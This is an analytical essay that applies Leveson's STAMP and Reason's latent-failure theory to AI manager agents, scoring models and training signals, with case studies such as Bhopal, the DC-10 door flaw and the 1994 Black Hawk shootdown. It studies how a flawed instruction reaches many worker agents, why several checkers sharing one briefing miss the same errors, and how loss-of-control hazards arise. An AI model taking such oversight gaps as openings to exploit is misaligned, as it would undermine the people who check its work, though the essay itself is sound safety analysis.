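# How mistaken goals and process models spread from high-level AI controllers

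## Controllers, goals, process models and latent conditions

Some AI systems set rules, targets or plans that many other programs or people follow. Suppose an AI agent managing a clean-up of a company's software tells 500 worker agents that a database table is no longer in use, when in fact the billing program reads it every night. Most of the workers never touch the table. One worker, whose task is to clear out old code beside it, deletes the table, and that night the billing run fails.

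The worker followed its instructions. The manager agent was wrong about the database, and the other 499 workers still have its mistake in their instructions. Safety researchers studied such mistakes in ships, aircraft and chemical plants long before AI agents existed. Two theories, one by the engineer Nancy Leveson and one by the psychologist James Reason, give reasons to expect that an error near the top of an organisation reaches further and stays hidden longer than an error by one person at the controls.

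### Safety as a control problem

Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, in which each broken part causes the next to break. Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, objected that this leaves out accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. Her April 2026 article, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives the example of a reactor that exploded in 2014 at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a short maintenance stop, and gas was building up in the reactor. Liquid had risen too high in a separation vessel, so an automatic device closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas.

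Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A safe system keeps its behaviour within certain constraints. For example, train doors must not close on a passenger, and reactor pressure must stay below a certain value. An accident happens when the system's controls do not adequately enforce one of these constraints.

A controller here is any person, organisation, program or AI agent that issues commands to a process and receives information back from it. Controllers are arranged in levels, and each level imposes constraints on the one below. For a regulated industry such as aviation, Leveson puts the legislature at the top, followed by regulators, company management, operations managers, and finally the operators and automatic devices that act on the physical process. Laws, standards and work instructions pass down the levels,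 while test reports, audits and incident reports pass up. The whole hierarchy is called the control structure, and a controller with another above it is a subordinate controller. A higher level may set only an objective and leave the means to others, but it then needs feedback on how well they are doing.

Control can break down at any level because nobody is responsible for a constraint, commands are unsafe, the level below does not carry them out, or feedback is missing or misread. In Leveson's example, an operations manager gives operators unsafe instructions and has no channel through which to learn that they are unsafe. In the database story, too, the trouble was that the workers obeyed the commands passed down to them.

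### Flawed goals and flawed process models

Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that a controller must meet. A household thermostat meets all of them in a small way:

- Goal condition: the controller must have a goal. The thermostat has to hold the room at a set temperature. In STAMP, the goals are the safety constraints that a controller must enforce.
- Action condition: the controller must be able to affect the state of the process. The thermostat can switch the heater on and off.
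- Model condition: the controller must be, or contain, a model of the process. The thermostat stores the current temperature and a rule about how heating changes it.
- Observability condition: the controller must be able to find out the state of the process. The thermostat has a temperature sensor.

The model in the third condition, called the process model, contains the current state of the process, the required relations among its variables, and the ways it can change. A human controller keeps it as a mental model, and a program may store it in a few variables. Higher-level controllers also need process models. In Leveson's example, a refinery manager must know how well the staff maintain the safety equipment, while the oil company's chief executive needs a much less detailed model of many more plants.

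A controller can go wrong in its goal or in its process model, which is its picture of the process it controls. If someone sets the thermostat in a baby's bedroom to 28 degrees by mistake, the sensor reads correctly and the heater responds, but the room settles at 28 because the goal is flawed. If the setting is a sensible 19 degrees but the thermostat hangs directly above a radiator, the sensor measures the warm air there and the heater switches off while the far side of the room is still cold. Here the goal is right but the process model is flawed, because the thermostat treats the air above the radiator as the temperature of the whole room. Accurate temperature readings would fix the second problem but not the first. More generally, if the harm would still happen with a perfect process model, the goal is at fault.

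(Leveson counts the set temperature among the contents of the thermostat's model as well as treating it as the goal, so the line is a little sharper here than in her book.)

The same test applies to the database example. With accurate information about the table, the manager agent would not have called it unused, so its process model was at fault. If the manager had instead ordered its workers to halve the number of tables, used or unused, better information would not have changed the order, so the goal would have been at fault.

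Some process models are false from the start. A Titan/Centaur rocket failed to deliver its Milstar satellite because of a typing error in the data its computer used to calculate steering commands. Leveson regards those data as part of the computer's process model, and finds a second false model among the developers above it, who each thought somebody else was testing the software with the real data when nobody was. Faulty feedback can also make a model false. The Mars Polar Lander's software interpreted sensor noise as touchdown and shut off the descent engines. Other models are true at first but become outdated. At Moerdijk, both the designers and the operators assumed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that warmed the reactor. Tests had once proved this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again.

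A flawed process model at one level can become a flawed goal at the level below. For example, a call-centre director who wrongly believes that short calls please customers may tell every team leader to keep calls under three minutes. The director has a flawed process model, while the team leaders have a flawed goal, even though their picture of the calls may be accurate. They can't tell from the target alone that it rests on a belief about customers.

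### Active failures and resident pathogens

STAMP describes where in a control structure an error occurs. James Reason's *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) adds how long an error can exist before it causes harm. It distinguishes active from latent human failures. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by front-line staff such as pilots, train drivers or control-room operators. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until they meet a local trigger. Their defining feature is that they exist well before anyone could recognise an accident in the making. They come mostly from people at a distance from the machinery, such as designers, senior decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff.

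Leveson and Reason both apply their theories to the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. Leveson sees a flawed process model, since the captain thought the doors were shut. Reason looks further back, to an overworked and undermanned crew and to managers who pressed hard for a tight schedule. He reads the official inquiry as finding that the people at the controls had inherited defects from poor design, conflicting goals and bad management decisions.

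Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that a body carries without illness until stress or a toxic agent lets them cause disease. No single factor is enough to cause the disease, and the more pathogens a system carries, the more likely it is that some of them will meet the right trigger. In the database story, the false statement about the table is the pathogen, the trigger is a task that happens to lead one worker to that table, and the deletion is the active failure. If no task had involved that table, the statement would have done no harm and nobody might ever have noticed it.

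Reason supported this with figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which in 1985 traced 180 events at nuclear plants to 387 root causes. He concluded that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them. That figure matches a single sub-category, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16 per cent of the 52 per cent that the institute attributed to human performance. Lack of knowledge or training, a slightly larger sub-category, is counted against the organisation, although the person who lacked the knowledge may well have been an operator. The split between operators and organisation therefore depends a good deal on who classified the causes.

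Reason called the comparison far from a workable theory, with terms that were still too vague, and said it would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident. This is a serious worry for any case study, because someone looking back from a disaster can nearly always find an earlier decision to blame.

Reason also changed his terms, and *Human error* (Reason, 2000) refers to latent conditions. It says the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be". *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives a hospital example. Someone programs an intravenous pump wrongly, which is the active failure. The latent condition is that the hospital uses several types of pump, which makes such slips more likely. Buying each type may have been reasonable at the time. A flawed goal or process model in a high-level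 controller is thus a latent condition of the mistaken kind. Fatigue and short staffing are latent conditions too, but they need not involve any false belief.

The 2000 article also contains Reason's best-known image, in which a system's defences are slices of Swiss cheese and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes this as a chain-of-events model, along with the falling dominoes of the 1930s, and Leveson complains that such models are easy to grasp but oversimplify causes. Both the Swiss cheese model and STAMP would lead an investigator of the deleted table to look beyond the worker. The investigator would use the first to find missing barriers, such as a permission check or a second reviewer, and STAMP to work out why the manager agent had a false picture and what feedback could have corrected it.

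### AI systems as high-level controllers

An AI system is a high-level controller when it sets rules, targets or plans for many other controllers, regardless of how sophisticated it is. A simple formula can be a high-level controller, but a very capable model that answers one person's question is not. Researchers have already applied Leveson's framework to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) places controllers and controlled processes at several levels of one structure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) takes a similar approach with STPA, the hazard-analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP, and lists as one hazard safeguards that do not match what the deployed model can do.

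The simplest high-level AI controller is a manager agent, which plans work and assigns it to worker agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, adopted this arrangement. Its agents at first had equal status, and they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated planners, which create the tasks, from workers, which "don't coordinate with other workers or worry about the big picture". Hundreds of workers ran at once, and in close to a week the system wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Feedback to the planners was still imperfect, and Lin lists waking them when their tasks complete as one of the improvements still to be made. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor and OpenAI both expect AI to take on entire projects in the near future.

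Anthropic documents a similar feature in its coding tool Claude Code. The Claude model writes a script that directs many subagents, for instance to convert 500 files, and a separate program runs it. Intermediate results stay in the script, and only the final answer returns to the model that wrote it. Users can read the script before they approve it, although some permission settings skip that prompt. The script can also have agents check one another's findings. The opening example of 500 workers is therefore plausible.

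A second form is the scoring model whose output determines what staff do. In a benefits office, for example, a program might give every claim a fraud score, and a rule might send each claim above a certain score to an investigator. The investigators make the visits, but the program determines whom they visit. Its goal is to predict whatever quantity its designers trained it to predict, and its process model is the relation it has learned between the details of a claim and that quantity. Unless someone collects the results of the visits and uses them to correct the program, it fails Leveson's observability condition.

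The third form acts on a model from outside. A training signal is the score that a developer's training process gives a model's answers so that the model produces more answers like the high-scoring ones. A standing instruction is text that the operator places before every conversation. Both shape every running copy of the model, and each copy is a subordinate controller that deals with its own user. Strictly, the higher-level controller is the company together with its training software, and the signal or instruction is its command. Leveson's framework allows for this because it includes control through design and manufacture as well as control by a controller that acts in the moment.

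| High-level controller | Subordinate controllers | Example of a flawed goal | Example of a flawed process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager agent | Worker agents | An order to halve the number of tables, used or not | A statement that a table in use is unused |
| Scoring model | Staff who act on the score | A score for past accusations of fraud, in place of fraud | A score that rests on claims from before a change in the rules |
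| Training signal or standing instruction | Every running copy of the model | A signal that favours long answers over correct ones | An instruction that gives last year's prices as current |

### Reach, time to first harm and time to diagnosis

We can compare a mistake in any of these systems with a slip by one operator using three measures. Reach is the number of subordinate controllers, and of people or decisions under them, that one flaw affects. Time to first harm is the time from when the flaw is introduced to when it first causes damage. Time to diagnosis is the time from that first damage to when someone recognizes the flaw that caused it.

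If the manager agent wrote its false line at noon on a Monday and the billing run failed late on Wednesday night, the time to first harm is about two and a half days. The reach is the 500 workers whose instructions contain the line, plus every customer whose bill did not go out. Only one worker acted on the line, and that count is worth reporting separately where the evidence allows.

On Thursday the company's engineers restore the table from a backup, and on Friday a different worker deletes it again. The engineers find the line in the plan at noon on the following Monday, so the time to diagnosis is about four and a half days. Thursday's repair does not end that period, because it restored the table but left the instruction in the plan. Reason's article of 2000 compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one by one while more keep coming, and latent conditions to the swamps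 in which they breed.

The three quantities do not always rise together. A wrong setting sent to every machine in a network has a large reach, but both times may be short because it does damage within seconds and has an obvious source. Real cases are harder to date than an invented one. The first damage may come long before anyone notices it, so an investigator has to estimate when it began. A flaw that arose gradually as the world changed, like the one at Moerdijk, may have no clear starting date.

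## Why errors made high in a control structure should spread further and surface later

Reason and Leveson both expect errors made high in a control structure to spread further and surface later. Reason follows a manager's decision down through an organisation, while Leveson looks at the commands and feedback that pass between controllers. Neither gives a figure for how much further or how much later. Simple arithmetic partly answers this, and it also shows that a mistake with a wide reach can do its first harm sooner than a local one.

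### How one decision becomes many unsafe acts

Reason divides a productive organisation into layers. Decision makers at the top set its goals for production and safety and share out money, equipment, people and time. Line managers, in departments such as training and maintenance, put those decisions into practice. Their actions shape the conditions staff work in, including their skill and workload. The layers below are the work itself and the defences that should stop a mistake from hurting anyone.

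A poor decision changes form as it passes down, and may appear as undermanning in operations and shoddy work in maintenance. A problem in one layer can also have several effects in the next, some of which other problems can cause too. Poor training can leave staff unaware of a hazard, or overloaded and short of time, but bad scheduling can also leave them short of time. An investigator who finds a hurried worker therefore can't tell from the hurry alone which department caused it, still less which decision above that department.

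The leak of methyl isocyanate that killed at least 2,000 people at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 shows how this can happen. In Leveson's account, the American parent company, Union Carbide, pressed the plant's managers to reduce losses without telling them how. The managers halved the maintenance and operating staff and cut the second-shift supervisor's post. They switched off the refrigeration unit, so the chemical was kept at nearly 20 degrees, although the operating manual allowed no more than 5. They then raised the alarm threshold from 11 degrees to 20 to match.

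On the night of the leak, a worker washed out some pipes, and nobody had inserted the metal disk that would have kept water out of the chemical tank. The person responsible for the disk had not come to work, and the job of supervising the washing no longer existed. The Indian government blamed the worker who washed the pipes.

Reason uses types and tokens to describe how the layers are related. Deficient training is a type of failure, and each weakness it produces is a token of that type. A token in one layer, such as time pressure, becomes the type behind many slips in the next. Most of those slips are impossible to foresee, so he thought it futile to prevent them one at a time and better to remove the type.

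Leveson reports that 16,000 American railway workers died in coupling accidents between 1888 and 1894, while managers blamed negligence and told workers to be more careful. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers, so that workers would not have to step between moving cars. By 1896, with the change still under way, the death rate had fallen by 35 per cent.

If a mistake's effects multiply at each layer, they can multiply most when the mistake is made at the top. Reason accordingly holds that the higher a person's position, the greater their opportunity to create latent failures. He lists this among the general assumptions that follow from his comparison with disease, but does not measure it.

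### Why managers learn of their mistakes late

Reason begins his explanation of the delay with the feedback managers receive. Production figures are quick and clear, and pleasant when the news is good. Information about safety is mostly negative, arrives irregularly and is often misleading, since a plant can follow dangerous practices for years without an accident. Money spent on production brings a fairly certain return, while money spent on safety may show no result in the short term. When the two compete, managers tend to favor production.

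Managers may also filter the bad news that does reach them, blaming a poor safety record on careless operators and pointing to the safety devices they have already installed. Most organisations collect reports of accidents and injuries, but only after the harm has happened. Some audit unsafe acts, though the results usually go no higher than supervisors. Reason found that organisations rarely had channels for reporting the latent failures themselves.

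Leveson describes a flaw in the DC-10 airliner that went uncorrected in this way after its first accident. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, part of the passenger floor gave way, and the control cables under it broke. The pilot had trained himself to steer with the engines alone, and he landed safely. Federal investigators and engineers at the firm that designed the fuselage recommended changes to the aircraft.

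McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, blamed the incident on the baggage handler who had closed the door, and decided only to stop handlers from forcing it. But the door could look properly closed from outside when it was not, and the cockpit warning could fail. In March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed as in the earlier incident, and 346 people died. The company blamed the ground crew again, and the aviation regulator ordered changes to every DC-10.

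The design flaw affected every aircraft of the type and everyone who loaded one. Engineers outside the company recognised it after the first accident, but the company, which could have fixed it, kept blaming baggage handlers throughout the 21 months before the second.

### What the nuclear figures can support

Reason assumed that latent failures originate mainly in the errors of senior decision makers, and added that people introduce them at every level. He also warned that his comparison with disease resembled the idea of "accident-prone" people, which was discredited when researchers found that the people with the most accidents kept changing. To avoid the same problem, he wanted a general set of warning signs shown to correlate with accidents in many kinds of system.

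The nuclear event reports he cites, from 1983 and 1984, contain more than two root causes each on average, which fits his view that accidents need several things to go wrong at once. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations attributed 52 per cent of the causes to human performance, 33 per cent to design and 7 per cent to manufacturing. Faulty procedures or documents made up 43 per cent of the human performance causes, or about 22 per cent of all causes. This category fits the idea of a mistake that spreads, because someone writes a procedure once and every shift then follows it.

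The figures are good evidence that most causes began away from the controls, in design offices, documents and maintenance, but poor evidence that most began with senior managers. Planning and scheduling, supervision and policy together made up 15 per cent of the human share, or about 8 per cent of all causes, which is no more than Reason traced to operators.

They also count only where causes began, not how many people each cause affected or how long it lay dormant, so they can't be used to test whether mistakes made higher up spread further or surface later. And because event reports are written only after an event, they leave out flaws that were never triggered.

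### A wrong command as an input to every controller below

In STAMP, a higher controller's commands are inputs to the controllers below it, and Leveson lists unsafe inputs among the basic causes of inadequate control. A wrong output from a higher controller goes to all its subordinates, whereas one operator's wrong reading affects the process that operator controls. Each subordinate may do its own job well and still cause harm.

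A flawed goal can spread the same way. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a screensaver that NASA gave to all its Space Shuttle employees before the *Columbia* accident. It counted down to the launch of a component for the International Space Station, which reinforced the message that the schedule came first, even though managers said that safety did. Staff can compromise safety by reliably pursuing such a goal.

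Feedback also takes time, and some kinds take longer than others. In Leveson's example of a public water supply, staff can measure chlorine quickly as a rough sign of contamination, while laboratory analysis is more accurate but slower. Higher in the control structure, a standard can take years to write or change. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that technology changes faster than management structures, and that law and regulation lag further behind. Meanwhile, the effects of a single decision can spread quickly through computer networks, and he cites the role of computerised trading in the Wall Street turbulence of 1987.

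Even prompt feedback may fail to correct a controller, because the controller interprets it with the same faulty process model. Leveson cites the Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996. Its navigation unit sent an error message, and the steering software read the message as flight data and gave the engine nozzles an unsafe command.

In the database story, the billing program reports that it can't find its table. A manager agent that wrongly believes the table is unused may conclude that the billing program is out of date and tell a worker to remove the program's reference to the table. The manager's false belief would lead it to misread an accurate report and make a second mistake.

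Subordinates can also improve on what they receive. Leveson notes that lower levels add detail to general goals and may need to modify instructions that are out of date. Rasmussen says that in practice people never follow rules to the letter, and points out that civil servants can strike by working according to the rules. A benefits officer who knows that a new rule would mistakenly cut off a family may find a way around it, so that the error does no harm in that office.

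Such departures don't always help. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents and often caused them, and that the information needed to tell the two apart is usually available only afterwards. They note that the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may call off a landing, which is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic. But at a busy airport, a pilot who broke off a landing came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

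How often AI worker agents correct a manager's mistake, and how often they carry it out, is a matter for experiment.

### What wide reach does to the timing

In this invented example, a company runs 500 AI worker agents that each do 20 tasks a day, or 10,000 in all. Normally 1 per cent of tasks fail. A manager agent then gives every worker a bad rule that raises the failure rate to 1.1 per cent.

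In 50 days one agent used to fail 10 times and now fails 11 times, which nobody could tell from bad luck. The whole company goes from about 100 failures a day to about 110. To separate a real change from chance, statisticians compare it with the standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure usually varies by luck. A rise of three standard deviations would occur by luck only about once in 740 checks. If p is the normal failure rate and d is the increase, the expected rise equals three standard deviations after this number of tasks:

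n = 9p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.001, n is about 89,000. The company completes that many tasks in about 9 days, while a single agent would take about 12 years.

Suppose that nine workers in ten see that the rule is wrong and quietly ignore it. The company then has one extra failure a day instead of ten. But the increase in its overall failure rate is also ten times smaller, and since the formula squares d, the company needs a hundred times as many tasks to detect it.

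| Who follows the bad rule | Records examined | Extra failures a day | Time until the rise is clear | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | That agent's own | 0.02 | About 12 years | About 90 |
| All 500 agents | The whole company's | 10 | About 9 days | About 90 |
| 50 of the 500 agents | The whole company's | 1 | About 2.4 years | About 890 |

The last row shows what happens when workers correct for the rule without reporting it. The 450 sensible workers protect their own tasks and remove most of the evidence, so the rule stays in force and does more total harm before it shows up in the figures. If one of them told the manager agent or a person about the rule, the statistics would hardly matter.

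Nine days is also a best case, because it assumes that someone combines the records. If each agent serves a different customer, and each customer sees only that agent's failures, nobody has all 10,000 daily results. The calculation also assumes that the company knows its normal failure rate. If the bad rule was there from the first day, the company would take 1.1 per cent to be normal, and comparing agents would not help because they all have the same rule. By contrast, if only one agent failed 10 per cent of its tasks, it would stand out from the others within a day.

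Some flaws do nothing until a rare situation arises, like the false statement about the database table. Suppose such a flaw causes a failure once in 100,000 tasks. A single agent with the flaw would first fail after 5,000 days on average, or nearly 14 years. Among 500 agents with the flaw, the first failure would come after 10 days on average.

The wide reach has brought the first harm 500 times sooner, but the cause is still not easy to see. The next failure comes about 10 days later and almost certainly involves a different agent. After a year there have been about 36 such failures, spread over nearly as many agents, among about 36,500 ordinary ones. By the same formula, detecting them from the company's failure rate would take more than 240 years. To find the cause sooner, someone has to notice that the 36 failures resemble one another and look for what the agents have in common.

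The latent failures Reason described could lie dormant for years partly because a plant or a ferry meets any particular trigger only now and then. A flaw in the instructions of 500 agents meets its triggers 500 times as often, so the first harm should come sooner when more agents share the flaw. Diagnosis may still take a long time, especially if each failure looks like the fault of the agent that made it.

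### When the checkers share the mistake

The usual protection against one controller's error is a second controller that checks the work. Suppose three AI checkers examine every result, and each misses 10 per cent of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same bad result 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they all miss the same 10 per cent because one briefing wrongly told them that a certain kind of change is always safe, the three together still miss 10 per cent. With 100 bad results a day, that means ten get through every day, instead of one every ten days on average.

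Even a small overlap in what the checkers miss greatly increases the share of errors that get past all of them. If each of the three misses 10 per cent of errors, including 1 per cent that all of them miss because of the briefing, and the rest of their misses are independent, about 1.1 per cent of errors get past all three. That is eleven times as many as would get past three fully independent checkers.

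Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Leveson and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose booster joints each had two rubber O-rings to hold back hot gas. The first ring's failure caused the second to fail, and managers had launched in cold weather partly because they trusted the spare. The researchers argue that redundancy protects well against parts that break at random but poorly against a design mistake, since the duplicates share it.

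Leveson makes a related criticism of Reason's Swiss cheese model. Reason called the chance of holes lining up in every defence "very small indeed". At Bhopal, the refrigeration, gas scrubber, flare, water sprays and several instruments were all out of action or inadequate at the same time. Multiplying their separate chances of failure would have made this combination seem nearly impossible, but the cost-cutting and poor engineering behind the failures made it much more likely. Reason's idea of latent failures allows for this, because a decision at the top can put holes in several defences at once, but the picture of separate slices makes it easy to forget.

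### Objections to the prediction

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable about the danger of judging in hindsight. A man enters the wrong number and his machine blows up. Some people blame him, until enlightened people arrive and blame the managers and designers who created the conditions for his mistake. The managers and designers protest that they couldn't have known the consequences and had deadlines to meet. When a small voice reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, they don't know what to answer.

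Hindsight is more of a problem for measuring how late an error surfaces than for measuring how far it spreads. Before anything goes wrong, anyone can count how many workers receive a manager agent's plan. To measure the delay, an investigator who already knows what happened has to decide when the mistake began.

Reason wanted his theory to help people find latent flaws before an accident, and inspectors can sometimes do this. In Leveson's account, Union Carbide's own auditors reported leaking valves, bad gauges and filter cleaning without the safety disk two years before the Bhopal leak. This is only partial evidence that the flaws predicted the disaster, because we would also need audits of similar plants that had the same flaws and no accident.

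In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason himself suggested that investigators might have shifted their attention too far towards causes remote in time and place from the accident. *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents* (2006), by Reason, Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès, returns to the problem. Remote influences such as commercial pressure or national culture are present in many organisations that never have an accident, so they do little to explain why a particular organisation had one.

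That is a good reason to be suspicious of vague causes, but not to ignore specific commands. An explanation such as "the company had a culture of haste" is hard to test. "The plan given to 500 workers listed the table as unused" is easier to test, because an engineer can change that line, rerun the task and see whether a worker still deletes the table.

Some counts of accident causes point the other way from the nuclear data. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) from Reason's model. It sorts accident causes into unsafe acts, their preconditions, poor supervision and organisational influences. They and their colleagues applied it to thirteen years of American accidents in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2007). Most causes lay with the aircrew and their environment, and far fewer with supervisors or organisations.

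Organisational causes may really be uncommon in aviation, or investigators may seldom have recorded them, since analysts can classify only what an accident report contains. Leveson favours the second kind of explanation, and says that the less people know about an accident, the more likely they are to attribute it to the operator. The aviation figures can't show which explanation is right, and like the nuclear figures they don't measure how far errors spread or how late they surface. They still give us reason not to assume that every front-line error has an important cause above it.

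Leveson's own theory raises a further difficulty. She rejects both event chains and the idea that an accident has a single "root cause", and an account in which one mistake at the top passes down to the bottom looks very like such a chain. She describes Bhopal as a slow decline with no single decisive choice. Rasmussen similarly found that at Zeebrugge the people who dealt with ship design, cargo, passengers and timetables each made local choices to save money or time, and none of them could see how those choices fitted together.

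The prediction therefore applies only to accidents in which a high-level controller passed an identifiable flaw in its goal or process model to several subordinates. Even then, a STAMP analysis also has to explain why nothing corrected the flaw. If the manager agent had checked the database's own log of which programs read the table, it might have corrected its false belief within a minute. The prediction that errors at the top surface later also assumes that feedback is weak.

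Other critics doubt how much anyone can control from above. In *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, Lintern and Kugler compare Leveson's approach with that of the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who stressed the need for staff to stay alert to small signs of trouble and defer to whoever knows most. They argue that no analysis foresees every hazard. The risk analysis for the Fukushima nuclear plant considered flooding from a typhoon, but not from a tsunami as large as those in the area's historical records.

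Rules can also create new dangers. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that passengers could not force. In March 2015 a Germanwings pilot locked the other pilot out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft. Lintern and Kugler also describe a 1996 merger of two American railway companies, in which managers imposed new procedures without understanding the details of the work and several accidents appear to have followed.

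These cases support the prediction more than they weaken it, because in each one a decision made far from the work affected everyone who did it. The cockpit doors also show that a decision with wide reach may not cause harm early if the trigger is rare enough. The doors may not have been a mistake, since they may have prevented hijackings that nobody can count. The objection applies mainly to the remedy. Lintern and Kugler want to keep the hierarchy, add people at every level who watch for trouble, and use only a few carefully chosen rules where the work is unpredictable.

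## The 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawk helicopters

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and an American radar aircraft was monitoring the area. Every controller between the President and the pilots was a person, so the case shows how mistakes spread through a hierarchy without AI.

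Leveson devotes a chapter of her book to the accident. She had a stake in the result, since Leveson, Allen and Storey state in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that they applied STAMP to the shootdown to evaluate the model. The General Accounting Office (GAO), an investigative agency of the US Congress, reviewed the Air Force's inquiry in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) after interviewing more than 160 people. That report is only a partial check on Leveson's analysis because she also draws on it.

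### The encounter

In April 1991, the United States and 12 other countries began an operation to protect and feed Kurds in northern Iraq. They banned Iraqi aircraft from the north of the country and set up a smaller security zone for the Kurds inside this no-fly zone. Army helicopters flew from Turkey to the security zone on most days, usually to the village of Zakhu, just across the border. On 14 April 1994, two of them flew on from Zakhu towards the town of Irbil, deep in the no-fly zone, with American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives aboard.

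The two F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters to search it for hostile aircraft before anyone else arrived. The lead pilot found a slow, low-flying aircraft on his radar and sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. He got no reliable reply and reported the contact to the radar aircraft. A controller on board answered "clean there", meaning that he saw nothing at that position. After a second report, he answered "hits there", meaning that he saw something, but he did not say whose it was.

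The encounter lasted seven minutes. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters once, mistook them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq also flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot then fired a missile.

### The chain of command

The President and the Defense Secretary authorised the operation, and the US commander in Europe set up a task force to run it from Incirlik air base in Turkey. Those at the top of the chain of command also wrote the rules of engagement, which determine when crews may fire. They made the rules cautious to slow down any confrontation, because so many countries had aircraft in the area.

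The task force's air component, at Incirlik in Turkey, controlled the Air Force planes. A separate Army coordination centre at Zakhu controlled the Black Hawks, which were based at Diyarbakir, also in Turkey. The air component was supposed to direct the helicopters' movements inside the no-fly zone, but no one below the task force's commanding general had full authority over both services.

The air component's commands reached the fighter pilots through a mission director on the ground, a command officer aboard the radar aircraft, and that aircraft's controllers. Pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to report to the command officer. The goal set at the top, to avoid shooting at friendly aircraft, was therefore sound, and the mistakes arose at the levels between the top and the pilots.

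### A mission that changed and a plan that did not

Leveson uses the term asynchronous evolution for a change in one part of a system without matching changes in the parts that depend on it. Such changes are a common reason process models go out of date.

In September 1991, the command in Europe sent more aircraft and withdrew much of the ground force. The task force started to revise its operations plan, but investigators found no sign that it finished the revision. The officer who had coordinated the Army helicopters with the air component left in the reorganisation, and nobody took over his duties. By 1994, key staff either did not know about the old plan or thought it too outdated to follow.

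Other people seem to have filled the gap at first, so it did not show up in routine flights. The last member of the task force staff who actively coordinated helicopter flights with the air component left in January 1994, and the helicopter unit had sent nobody to the weekly scheduling meetings since December. When the accident happened, the formal gap was about 31 months old, but the practical gap may have been only three or four.

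This flaw was in the goal, because most key staff in the task force and the air component did not think coordinating helicopters was part of their job. Better information would not have corrected the flaw, as the flight of 14 April showed. It affected every fighter and helicopter unit in the operation, which flew as many as 30 to 40 fighters on a typical day.

### A flight that the air component did not know about

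The Air Force planned its flights weeks ahead, while the Army often chose a helicopter's destination the day before. Each evening the Army sent a list of the next day's flights to the task force's communications centre at Incirlik. The list usually arrived too late for the daily order, which gave each unit its schedule, and there was no procedure for passing the list to the air component. The order therefore gave the helicopters' times only as "as required", and the timetable that fighter pilots strapped to their knees left the helicopters out.

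The flight to Irbil should have been easier to include than most, because the Army asked for permission on 12 April and the general approved it on the 13th. By that evening the communications centre knew the destinations, but nobody passed them to the air component's schedulers, the mission director or the command officer on the radar aircraft.

As a result, the F-15 pilots' process model was wrong. Neither the timetable, the morning briefing, the sheet of last-minute changes, the mission director nor the command officer mentioned a helicopter in the zone. All five sources relied on an air component that lacked the information, so they were not the separate checks they appeared to be. The pilots had also read a standing order that no aircraft could enter before the fighters had searched the zone. Army helicopters had an official exemption, but nobody had told the pilots.

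Fighters were supposed to stay above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400 feet, so they seldom met and the problem normally stayed hidden. It led to the shootdown when F-15s made a search while helicopters were in the zone, outside their usual area, and the fighters came down to look at them.

The flaw did not affect every fighter squadron. F-16 pilots often flew low and might have collided with a helicopter, so staff in their squadrons asked the communications centre for the helicopter times and collected them, but the F-15 squadron across the street did not. The F-16 staff protected their own pilots but left the air component's procedure unchanged, like the invented workers who quietly ignored a bad rule.

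The F-16 squadrons' solution also misled the general. He flew with one of those squadrons, saw helicopter times in its briefings, and assumed every squadron had them.

### Beliefs about where the helicopters went

The general had a second reason to think that the system worked. He had often travelled as a passenger on the Black Hawks and heard their pilots report positions to the radar aircraft, using code names for places. Because he had heard only the pilots' end of the conversation, he formed a false process model in which the controllers were following the flights. The controller who took the call on 14 April did not know that "Lima" meant Irbil. At a later court-martial, the defence could not find one crew member at the radar crews' home base who had ever used the code names.

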